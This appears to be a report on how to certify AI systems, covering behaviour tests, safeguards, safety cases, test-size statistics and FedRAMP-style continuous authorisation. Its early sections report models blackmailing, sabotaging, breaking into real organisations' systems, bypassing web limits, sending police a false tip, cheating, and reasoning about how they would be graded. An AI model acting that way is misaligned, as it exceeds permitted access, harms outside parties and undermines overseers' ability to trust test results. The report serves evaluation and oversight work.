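Kutasov and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a set of Anthropic tests in which Claude could pursue a goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They generated tens of thousands of similar situations and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the wrongdoing. With about 10,000 examples, the average rate of misconduct on the tests fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for acting well, and to about 1% with a larger set of examples.

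Training on cases like those in the blackmail test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. The researchers consider this training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder for them to detect without doing much to prevent it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on such cases. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

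The researchers had more success with examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training on these improved scores on the original tests by the same amount with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model performed best overall on misaligned behaviour in an older version of the audits. A certifier who saw only the test scores could not have told the two approaches apart. The audits are themselves tests, and the experiments used older models, but the comparison shows that a certifier needs to know what a developer trained on as well as how the model scored.

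OpenAI ran into a dispute of this kind when it launched GPT-6 Astra. During earlier testing, its models had gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then created a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when given a very hard or impossible task. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

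A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects that the situation was contrived and that, in at least half of the runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. This weakens the zero result as evidence of restraint, though it does not show that the model would misbehave in real use. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded its system card to explain how the test related to the model's training and which tests it had built afterwards. OpenAI also said that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

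### What came to light at Anthropic

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's computer system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic did not discover this until August, according to SecurityWeek.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it announced that three other models had compromised real systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the tests with Anthropic, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The review missed the batch of records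 containing the January case, which Anthropic found while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that was investigating.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases, some of them on federal, state and local government websites. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and worked around limits on its web access. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins. Fortune reported that in one of these cases, from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. According to The Business Times, the police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it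 unacceptable. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

These events involved a failed control as well as troubling behaviour. The control, which separated the cybersecurity tests from the internet, had a specification, a location and a pass condition. Someone inside the test environment could have tried to load a public website and learned within a minute that the separation had failed. Nobody could have checked the models' behaviour so quickly. The tests measured whether a model could complete a hacking exercise, and nobody could tell from a score that the target was real. Reviewers had to read the records of what the models did, and their first attempt missed some of it. Some of the October cases came from Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude, so a certifier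 who looked only at test results would have missed those too.

### Can better tests solve the problem?

Certifiers already accept evidence from attempts to make a system fail. FedRAMP's assessors use penetration testers, and a buyer learns what these skilled people tried and what they found. A sensible buyer does not take a failed attack as proof that a cloud service is unbreakable. A certificate for the chatbot could similarly report attempts to make it fail, with the testers' qualifications, the time they spent and the kinds of question they asked.

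Controls and behaviour also differ when the provider repairs a fault. Engineers who find an open port can close it and check that it stays closed. But developers who find that a model gives bad advice may train it to handle the cases the assessor found, and experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show that such training can change little about how the model behaves in other cases. After a repair, an assessor should therefore test with new cases as well as the old ones.

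Tests are harder to game when they are hidden and changed regularly, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have not seen. For one set of tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half the attacks from an attacking model that it had not used to create training data. It also built a cybersecurity test from vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Benefits rules also change often enough to give an assessor new questions. However, outsiders cannot check whether a hidden test is any good, and a model may recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the test.

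Narrower claims help more, because "safe" is too vague to test, but an assessor can test whether the chatbot tells eligible claimants that they do not qualify. Gray Swan tested for one kind of behaviour, cheating, in 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra's true rate may be higher if it recognised some of the scenarios as tests, but a gap that large is useful to a buyer even if neither figure is exact.

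Someone must still choose the right narrow claim. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) points to a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A certificate that covers only questions about income limits could be accurate and still miss the errors that cost claimants most.

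### Certifying the safeguards instead

If a model's behaviour is hard to predict, a certifier could concentrate on the controls around it. Srivastava gives the example of a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The claim "the model never approves an excessive refund" is about behaviour. A control would be a check on the company's server that rejects any refund above a limit, whatever the model produces. An assessor can test this check by submitting a refund above the limit, and evaluation awareness doesn't affect the result because the server does not depend on the model's judgement.

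AI developers use safeguards of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Unlike the refund limit, this safeguard has to recognise behaviour, so it can make mistakes. An assessor can verify that it is switched on as easily as with any other control, but can validate it only by measuring how many attempts it misses and how many harmless actions it blocks.

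The benefits chatbot falls between these examples. Its most harmful output is a wrong sentence, which no server limit can identify. The provider could stop the chatbot from judging eligibility and send claimants to a conventional form that applies fixed rules. An assessor could check the form much more easily, but the agency would lose much of the help it wanted to buy. Or the provider could have a caseworker review every discouraging reply before the claimant sees it. Software would then have to recognise discouraging replies in two languages, and the agency would need enough caseworkers to read them all.

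Srivastava's method uses a formula that shows where each kind of evidence belongs:

E[L] = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | H, F]

E[L] is the average loss, here per conversation, from one kind of failure. P(F) is the probability that the failure happens, and P(H | F) is the probability that it then causes harm despite the safeguards. E[S | H, F] is the average severity of that harm. Tests of behaviour estimate P(F), and tests of safeguards estimate P(H | F).

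Suppose the chatbot drafts a wrong rejection in one of every 200 conversations with qualifying claimants, and a caseworker catches four out of five. A wrong rejection then reaches one claimant in a thousand (0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001). The provider could meet the agency's limit without improving the model. However, the assessor would have to test the caseworkers on errors the chatbot actually makes, because they might catch obvious mistakes that an assessor invented but miss the plausible ones that the chatbot tends to write.

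Srivastava acknowledges that the formula leaves out harm that occurs without a failure. If the agency's published rules are wrong, the chatbot can quote them accurately and turn away people who qualify, even though every safeguard works as intended.

### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to use. It divides this claim into smaller ones and supports each separately, so evidence about behaviour and evidence about controls can support different parts of the conclusion.

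For the benefits chatbot, the main claim might be that it wrongly turns away at most one qualifying claimant in a thousand. Three claims would support this. The first would be that the chatbot rarely drafts a wrong rejection, with test results as evidence. The second would be that caseworkers catch most of those drafts, with evidence from a trial in which they reviewed real errors. The third would be that no draft can bypass the caseworkers, which an assessor could check directly. The argument would also include its assumptions, for example that the test conversations resemble those of real claimants.

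Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* makes an argument of this kind for its model Claude Opus 4. The argument draws on tests of the model's abilities, audits of its alignment, monitoring data and experience with similar models. Anthropic considers several ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe and estimates how much reassurance the evidence gives about each. It finds strong reassurance about harms that would require the model to work reliably and undetected for a long time, and less about harms from a single action. The report also covers Claude Opus 4.1, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

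A buyer could not see that difference between long schemes and single actions from a test score alone. But a developer that writes its own safety case will naturally look for evidence in its favour, and a persuasive argument can rest on a weak assumption. Srivastava adds rules to make the structure stricter. For example, an assessor should credit a safeguard only after it has worked under realistic failure, and should never treat an unresolved question as safe. He concedes that a record can satisfy all the rules even if the system is unsafe. He has tried the method only on an invented refund agent, and nobody has shown that it leads to better decisions.

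An outside assessor can improve a safety case by looking for flaws in it. In the benefits example, the assessor might find that the provider used the same grader to count the chatbot's errors and to decide which ones the caseworkers had caught. If that grader applied benefits law incorrectly, both results could look better than they should, and multiplying them would greatly understate the danger. If the assessor also found that nobody had tested the caseworkers on Spanish replies, the certifier could refuse the certificate or limit it to English.

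## How much testing does a claim about behaviour need?

A safety case for the benefits chatbot would rest partly on a measured error rate, so the assessor has to decide how many conversations to test. Suppose the agency now wants to make a stricter claim that covers every kind of harmful mistake, namely that the chatbot gives harmful wrong advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. "Harmful" means that a claimant who followed the advice would lose money or miss a deadline. If the assessor runs a set of realistic conversations and finds no harmful advice, the strength of that evidence depends on how many conversations were in the set.

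### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the chatbot's true rate of harmful advice. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the assessor rules out any rate at which such a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest rate that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

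After n conversations without a failure, the upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. After 300 clean conversations, the assessor can claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 100.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations takes 29,956 test conversations without a failure. Software can run that many cheaply, but if a benefits expert needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all takes about 1,500 hours.

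The 95% means that a chatbot at or above the limit would pass such a test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that a chatbot that passed has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on how good such chatbots usually are.

Public safety tests are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 questions. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 times, ten times the agency's limit, would pass all 520 prompts of the AdvBench suite 59% of the time. Kaur still sees value in such tests, since 299 trials without a failure are enough to support a claim that a model misbehaves less than once in 100 times. But a claim of less than once in a million would need about three million trials. For harms that rare, Kaur argues, certifiers should stop asking for larger benchmarks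 and rely on other kinds of evidence.

### Good chatbots that fail

The zero-failure test can also reject good systems. A chatbot that gives harmful advice once in 100,000 conversations fails at a tenth of the rate the agency allows, yet there is a 26% chance that it would fail at least once in 29,956 conversations and the assessor would reject it.

The assessor can reduce this risk by allowing one failure and testing more. The test then needs about 47,400 conversations, so that a chatbot at the limit has only a 5% chance of failing at most once.

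| Failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of rejecting a chatbot ten times better than the limit | Chance of rejecting a chatbot twice as good as the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 26% | 78% |
| 1 | About 47,400 | 8% | 69% |
| 2 | About 63,000 | 3% | 61% |

A provider whose chatbot is only twice as good as the limit requires will probably fail any of these tests. A strict limit therefore favours providers who can beat it by a wide margin or pay for a very large test.

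### Retries

A chatbot whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 should not get a certificate, but it has a 1 in 20 chance of passing the zero-failure test. If the provider can resubmit it unchanged for a fresh test, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. After 14 attempts, the chance is just over 50%.

A ban on retries would be unfair to a provider whose good chatbot failed by bad luck. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) compares ways to make retries safer. One is to halve the permitted chance of a false pass at each attempt, starting from 2.5%, so that the total never exceeds 5% however many times the provider retries. For the benefits chatbot, the first attempt would need about 36,900 clean conversations and the fifth about 64,600.

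deVadoss simulated 24 submissions in a row, each tested on 400 cases. Repeating the same test certified 94% of the acceptable systems, but in 23% of the simulated sequences it also certified at least one system that was exactly at the limit. Halving reduced that 23% to 1%, but certified only 21% of the acceptable systems, because the standard rose while the sample stayed at 400. Under a third method, alpha-investing, a provider earns back part of its allowance with each pass. This certified 92% of the acceptable systems. It keeps down the share of certificates that are wrong, but not the chance of ever issuing a wrong one, which was 34%. The simulated systems were invented, so these figures illustrate the trade-off and do not predict how a real scheme would perform.

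All these rules depend on an accurate count of attempts. A provider could resubmit the chatbot under another product name, or try several assessors privately and publish only the passing result. To prevent this, the scheme owner could require assessors to register every test before it begins, and could count attempts by company rather than by product.

A retry can also happen inside a single test. *CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a method for testing AI systems trained by trial and error, suggests adding trials only while a pass is still possible. This saves money, but the assessor has to plan for it. Suppose the assessor sees one failure in the first 29,956 conversations and then decides to continue to 47,400, with one failure allowed. A chatbot whose failure rate is at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

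### Similar questions

The formula assumes independent trials. An assessor who needs 30,000 conversations might write 3,000 scenarios and have software produce ten variants of each, but variants of the same scenario are not independent. For example, the ten variants might be different wordings of a question about housing support from a widow with a part-time job. If the chatbot misunderstands the rule for widows, it will probably get several of the ten wrong, and if it understands the rule, the other nine add little information.

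Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the assessor needs about 110,800 conversations instead of 29,956. Kaur cautions that this correction is approximate and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ between scenarios. With the same figures, that model requires about 69,000 conversations, so the standard correction is conservative here.

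Repeating the same questions has a similar drawback. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. An assessor who asks 300 questions 100 times each has 30,000 conversations, but learns much more about those 300 questions than about the rest. Some repetition is still worthwhile, because one good answer to a risky question is weak evidence that the next will be good. In the 2,128 agent runs reported in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), agents from all the model families did damage they could not undo, but no task went wrong on every run.

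The assessor should also count failures and trials in the same unit. Kaur describes a test in which Anthropic put 328 harmful prompts to its model Claude 2 and took five responses to each. Anthropic reported that four prompts had produced a bad response, but not how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. A reader can therefore work out the failure rate per prompt but not per response. Users would care about the rate per response, because responses are what they receive.

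### Grader error

To avoid 1,500 hours of expert reading, the assessor might use a language model as the grader. Let r be the share of real failures that the grader catches and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The rate the assessor measures is then

measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use this formula at Pinterest, where language models check posts for rule-breaking. When violations are rare, the second term dominates. Suppose the chatbot is exactly at the limit and a very good grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000. In 29,956 conversations, it would flag about three real failures and 30 good answers. A perfect chatbot would also get about 30 flags, so it would fail a test that allowed none.

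Correcting for the machine grader's errors does not make it practical to test for such a rare failure. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares the measured failure rate with an adjusted limit, f + (r − f) × the original limit, where r is the share of real failures the grader flags and f is the share of good answers it wrongly flags. Both are estimated from answers that people have labelled. Here the adjusted limit is 0.00109, and a perfect chatbot would score 0.00100, so the assessor must know f extremely precisely to tell them apart. Even with unlimited machine-graded conversations, experts would have to label about 330,000 good answers before a perfect chatbot had an even chance of passing. That is 11 times as much reading as grading the whole zero-failure test by hand. The method is better suited to common failures, and the paper illustrates it with a tolerated failure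 rate of 25%.

A simpler remedy is for experts to read every flagged answer, which in this example means about 33 answers. This removes the false alarms but does not catch failures that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The language model that graded the conversations had often recorded problems in its notes, but the developers had not connected its scores to the pass-or-fail decision. This was a small study of one company's product, but the same problem can affect any zero-failure test. No formula can recover the true failure rate from a count of zero if the grader could not have produced any other result.

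The assessor therefore has to test the grader on a separate collection of known harmful answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. For a failure this rare, a representative sample of 1,000 conversations would probably contain no failures, so it could reveal false alarms but not misses. If the separate collection has 29 harmful answers and the grader catches them all, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of answers like those. To allow for the 10% it might miss, the assessor has to increase the main test from 29,956 to about 33,300 clean conversations. This adjustment is valid only if the 29 answers resemble the chatbot's own mistakes.

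### Which conversations the bound covers

A bound applies only to the population from which the assessor drew the sample. Kaur describes an extreme case in which a system fails only on a type of question that is almost absent from the test but very common in real use. However large the test is, it finds almost no failures, even though the system fails nearly everyone who uses it. Even if the questions match those in real use, the system may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently.

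An overall rate can also hide a high failure rate in a small group. In one of deVadoss's examples, the limit is 5%, and the system fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of users and 2% of the time for everyone else. It would pass a test of 400 random cases 85% of the time. If a tenth of the benefits agency's claimants write in Spanish, a test of 29,956 conversations with no failures includes about 3,000 in Spanish and supports a claim of only about 1 in 1,000 for those claimants. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000 for them, the assessor would need 29,956 conversations in Spanish alone, again with no failures.

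Sampling difficult cases more heavily finds failures sooner, but finding none is then weaker evidence about the whole population. Pinterest samples risky posts more heavily and then reweights the results so that the estimate stays unbiased. Suppose a tenth of conversations concern complicated claims and the assessor draws half of the 29,956 samples from these. The other half must then cover the remaining nine-tenths, and the upper bound on the failure rate for the whole population rises to about 1 in 5,600, unless the assessor assumes that ordinary claims fail no more often than complicated ones.

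The provider has an incentive to describe the population favourably, because a sample full of easy questions is easier to pass. Before launch, the assessor can compare the provider's description with the agency's old letters and calls. After launch, real conversations will show whether the description was accurate. If the agency later lets the chatbot answer questions about a benefit that was not in the sample, the old result supports no claim about those answers.

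### What adversarial testing can support

No number of ordinary conversations puts a limit on the chance that a persistent fraudster will get another claimant's bank details.

For this risk the assessor can hire skilled testers to attack the chatbot, but must count each campaign as one trial, as Kaur does, because each question in it depends on the answers before it. A tester who sends 100 messages in one campaign has made one attempt. If 29 separate campaigns all fail, and the testers are similar in skill, time and tools, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that such a campaign succeeds less than 10% of the time. This is a much weaker claim than 1 in 10,000, and it does not cover attackers with better tools or more time.

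A failed attack means little unless the testers would have succeeded against a flawed system. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, a system known to have the flaw. For the chatbot, the assessor could prepare a version that leaks claimants' data under certain conditions and see how often the testers find the leak. Suppose they break into 90% of flawed systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed attack is then nine times as likely against an acceptable system as against a flawed one. If they broke into 85% of the acceptable systems, the ratio would be only 1.5. The testers' method therefore has to succeed much less often against acceptable systems than against flawed ones, in addition to having a high success rate against flawed ones.

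The amount of testing a claim needs also depends on whether an attacker keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where an AI agent has failed ten separate tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support that claim for only ten attempts. The calculation assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the tests. For the benefits chatbot, the assessor should check whether a fraudster who extracts a claimant's date of birth in one attempt can use it in a later one.

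### What to write on the certificate

For claims about rates, Srivastava's R-BED framework, published in November 2026, requires the assessor to fix the acceptable rate before the test. It counts the claim as supported only if the upper confidence bound is at or below that rate. Otherwise the claim is unresolved, even if the observed rate is below the acceptable one. One failure in 29,956 conversations is an observed rate well under 1 in 10,000, but the upper bound is about 1 in 6,300, so the agency's claim would remain unresolved.

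The rule prevents an assessor from seeing the result and then choosing a limit that it meets, but it does not determine what the limit should be. If the chatbot handles 200,000 conversations a year, a rate of 1 harmful answer per 10,000 conversations means 20 harmful answers a year. The agency has to decide whether it can accept that and how it would help the people affected.

"95% confidence" needs a definition because it can refer to a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval. Srivastava's table of trial counts uses a one-sided bound, like the one derived above, but his worked example of a refund agent uses the upper end of a two-sided interval. That is stricter, and would raise the requirement for the chatbot from 29,956 conversations to 36,887. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests recommends that evaluators report such uncertainty and avoid claims that go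 beyond what they tested.

A certificate for the benefits chatbot could contain these entries:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Rate | Harmful wrong advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, a limit fixed before testing |
| Result and confidence | No failures in 33,300 conversations, each from a different scenario; 95% confidence, one-sided |
| Population | Random sample of the agency's enquiries from the past two years, in English and Spanish; no separate claim for Spanish |
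| Not covered | Deliberate attacks, and benefits absent from the sample |
| Grader | A named model and version that caught 29 of 29 known harmful answers; benefits experts read every flagged answer |
| Attempts | First submission of this chatbot to any assessor, with no earlier trial runs on the same questions |

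## How can a certificate stay valid while the system changes?

Such a certificate describes the chatbot as it was when the assessor tested it. Suppose that was in January. In February the agency raises its income limits, in March the provider rewrites the chatbot's instructions to shorten its replies, and in May the developer withdraws the language model and offers a newer one. By June, claimants are using a system that no assessor has examined, although the certificate doesn't expire for months.

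Like AI systems, cloud services change constantly. Parts of the US government have responded with continuous authorisation, which lasts only while regularly updated evidence supports it. An official still decides whether to accept the risk, but relies on current measurements instead of last year's documents.

### From yearly documents to daily measurements

Providers on FedRAMP's older Rev5 route describe their controls in a System Security Plan. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) reports that these plans often run from 800 to more than 1,000 pages and may no longer match the service by the time someone reads them.

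The new rules replace the plan with a record that the provider keeps up to date, in prose and in machine-readable form. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires a provider on the 20x route to explain, for each Key Security Indicator, what it measures, how often, and how it knows the measurement is accurate. A Class C provider must also include daily results for up to a year. In October 2026, FedRAMP added that these results must show the status of the provider's repeated checks, so a reader can see whether the checks were working.

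FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 of these outcomes. Two of them are that the provider logs and monitors changes to its service and that it tests whether it can recover from an incident. FedRAMP calls the repeated checking "persistent validation". FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers in the second 20x pilot to repeat checks on machines at least every seven days, or every three days at the Moderate level. They had to repeat checks on matters that depend on people, such as training, every three months. If a check found a problem or failed to run, the provider had to treat that as a security weakness and deal with it.

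Agencies receive a summary every three months. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires it to cover recent and planned changes, known weaknesses the provider has decided to accept, and serious incidents. Each agency must read the summary and consider whether the risk it accepted has changed.

An outside assessor still examines every indicator once a year. An earlier draft, FedRAMP's *RFC-0017 Persistent Validation and Assessment Standard*, would have limited follow-up assessments to what the provider had significantly changed since the last one. That would have been cheaper, but a full yearly assessment can catch important changes that the provider failed to notice or record.

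### One indicator, from raw data to green light

One of the 46 indicators requires providers to keep reviewing whether their machines are configured to limit network traffic. Suppose a provider has 400 servers. Every night, a program looks up the servers in the provider's inventory, retrieves each one's firewall rules from the cloud host and compares them with an approved set. It then sends some forbidden traffic to check that the firewalls block it. If three servers fail, the program records that 397 of 400 passed and alerts an engineer. The result goes into the daily data, and later into the monthly and yearly summaries.

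Then the company opens a second account with 50 more servers, and nobody gives the program access to it. The program still finds 400 servers. Once the engineer repairs the three faulty ones, the dashboard turns green, although nobody has checked the 50 in the second account.

FedRAMP therefore tells assessors to examine the measuring system as well as the security system. They should establish which machines the check is meant to cover, where the data comes from, and how the program processes it. They should also find out what counts as a failure, how the provider responds to one, and whether the final report preserves the result and its context. An assessor might find the missing servers by comparing the inventory with the company's bills from its cloud host. An imperfect result, such as 397 out of 400, may mean that the check is sound and has found a real weakness.

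The same precautions apply to the benefits chatbot. A weekly report might show no harmful advice in 500 conversations because the sampling program skipped conversations that claimants abandoned, possibly including many where the chatbot discouraged someone. Or the grader might have lost its connection for two days while the software counted every ungraded answer as a pass. To test the measuring system, the assessor could secretly add a few known harmful answers to each week's sample. If the grader missed them, the agency should not count that week's clean result as evidence.

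### What the 20x pilots showed

The first pilot ran from April to September 2025 and produced 26 submissions and 12 Low authorisations, according to Knox Systems' *FedRAMP 20x Pilot*. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* describes some submissions as extremely good and others as "terribly confusing", and concludes that providers would have to involve their engineers heavily. MeriTalk reported that FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said his programme had received too many submissions and lacked the staff to handle them.

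FedRAMP restricted entry to the second pilot of its 20x route and planned to grant ten Moderate authorisations between mid-October and mid-December 2025. It received 14 qualifying submissions, but granted the first authorisations only on 6 March 2026 and six more by 27 April, according to FedRAMP (2026). Providers had to automate the checks for at least 70% of the indicators, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. FedRAMP concluded that the indicators adapted easily to the higher security level and opened the route widely in June.

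Teuscher, who led several submissions to the first pilot, needed only one or two full-time engineers, helped by AI tools and evidence from earlier audits. FedRAMP, though, found that no participant wanted to reuse existing assessments such as SOC 2. Both can be true, because a company can reuse its own evidence and still want a new assessor's opinion. But Teuscher's is one account, from an enthusiastic participant who had already worked for a compliance software vendor. Such vendors were also the largest group in the first pilot and were unusually well prepared to automate their evidence.

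These results show that companies can produce this kind of evidence and that FedRAMP can review it, but not whether it reveals more weaknesses than the old documents did. To find out, FedRAMP could plant the same faults in comparable services and see which kind of assessment finds more.

### The Defense Department's version

The Defense Department applies the idea to authorisation itself. Its ordinary authorisations usually expire after a fixed period, often three years. In a February 2022 memorandum, the department set three conditions for a continuous authority to operate. The team that runs the system must continuously monitor its security controls, be able to respond to attacks as they happen, and follow an approved design for DevSecOps, a way of working in which every software release passes through automated security checks.

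The official approves both the current software and the team's way of building and defending software. The team can then put new releases into use without a separate authorisation, as long as it keeps meeting the conditions.

A benefits agency could copy the first two conditions with little change by monitoring the chatbot's settings and errors and having staff ready to switch it off. The third condition is harder to copy. An automated check can block a release that contains a known software flaw, but the agency would also need a check that blocks a model that misunderstands the rule for widows, and that check is only as reliable as its test questions and grader.

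### Permission and notice

FedRAMP once required providers to seek approval before making a major change. Under the process in its *Significant Changes*, the provider met the agency's authorising official to present an analysis of the security effects. Unless they agreed that the change was routine, the provider wrote a formal request and engaged an assessor. In April 2025, FedRAMP (2025) announced plans to replace these requests with notices, on the principle that an authorisation includes the authority to make changes.

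FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes by type. Companies seeking a 20x certificate have had to follow these rules since 4 July 2026, and those that already hold one must follow them from 1 January 2027.

| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular security patches | No notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing agency data to a new service | Notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing |
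| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that uses agency data in a new way | Notify agencies 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again after finishing and after checking the result |
| Change of class | Moving from Class B to Class C | Obtain a new assessment |

For transformative changes, FedRAMP also recommends an outside review beforehand if a person needs to judge the security decisions. In an emergency, a provider can make any of the first three kinds of change immediately and supply the notices and assessment afterwards.

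Notices suit security well because a provider that had to wait for permission to fix a known vulnerability would leave its customers exposed. The types also reflect the main concern of a security programme, which is what happens to the agency's data.

They suit behaviour less well. The provider could add a new model to the benefits chatbot and tell the agency two weeks later, as long as it sent agency data nowhere new. At 200,000 conversations a year, the chatbot would have held about 7,700 conversations by then. If the new model gave harmful advice once in 100 conversations, about 77 claimants would have received it before the agency knew about the change. Delaying a model upgrade also usually does less harm than delaying a security patch, because claimants can keep using the version that passed the test. A certificate of behaviour should therefore require testing before most model changes,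 with an emergency exception for changes that stop a known harm.

### What can change in an AI system

The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and changing them can affect any answer. The system prompt is the provider's standing instructions. Tools let the model act outside the conversation, for example by looking up a claimant's case. Retrieval data is the material the chatbot searches before it answers, which here is the benefit rules. Filters block certain questions or replies. The claimants can also change while the software stays the same, for example if a factory closes and hundreds of people ask about unemployment benefits for the first time.

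A scheme for the benefits chatbot could set these triggers:

| What changes | Notice or partial retest | Suspend the certificate until retested |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new version that is not yet in use, tested before release | A new version that reaches claimants untested |
| System prompt | Corrected spelling, with a short check; a new tone, with a wider sample | New instructions on how to judge eligibility |
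| Tools | A new search of public office hours | Access to claimants' files, or the power to submit a claim |
| Retrieval data | Yearly income limits, with tests of the affected questions | Replacement of the whole rulebook |
| Filters | A stricter filter, with a count of the useful replies it blocks | Removal of a filter that the safety case relies on |
| Users | More questions about a benefit already tested, with a new sample | Use by another agency with different rules |

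Suspending the certificate does not by itself switch off the chatbot. The agency could return to the tested version or restrict the chatbot to subjects that the change did not affect. However, it can return to an old model only while the developer still offers it, so the contract should require enough notice of a withdrawal for the replacement to be tested.

A full retest against the limit of 1 in 10,000 would again take experts about 1,500 hours. Instead, the assessor could put the same questions to the old and new versions, use software to find the answers that differ in substance, and ask experts to read only those. If 5% differ, that would take about 75 hours. The software could miss a difference that matters, such as a missing "not", so experts should also read a sample of the answers it marks as unchanged. The assessor should keep the questions secret and add new ones each time.

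Frequent retests also bring back the problem of retries. If the provider released a version every month and each was exactly at the limit, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of the 12 would pass. AIUC-1's quarterly tests take place whether or not the system has changed. A scheme needs both scheduled tests and tests triggered by reported changes, because a system can change suddenly between scheduled tests and some changes go unreported.

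### Settings can be read, but answers must be judged

Software can check most of the chatbot's configuration every few minutes by comparing the system prompt, filters and benefit rules with the files the assessor examined, and raise an alarm if a single character differs. The weights are harder to check because they are on the developer's computers. The provider sees only the model's name and version number, so it has to rely on the developer to change the version number whenever the model changes.

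Someone still has to collect and judge conversations to find the rate of harmful advice. An unchanged configuration is still useful evidence, because it means the old test results describe the same software. But claimants may have started asking different questions, or a change in the law may have made last month's correct answer wrong, without any change to the configuration.

Asking a system the same small set of questions every day can help an assessor detect unannounced changes. If a chatbot answers 200 questions consistently for three months and then answers 30 of them differently overnight, the assessor should investigate even if the version number has not changed. The different answers would show that something had probably changed, but not whether the new answers were worse.

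### What real conversations can add

Monitoring in production uses claimants' real conversations, so the assessor does not have to guess what they will ask. It also reduces the problem of evaluation awareness because the model is not in a test, though it might still mistake some real conversations for tests.

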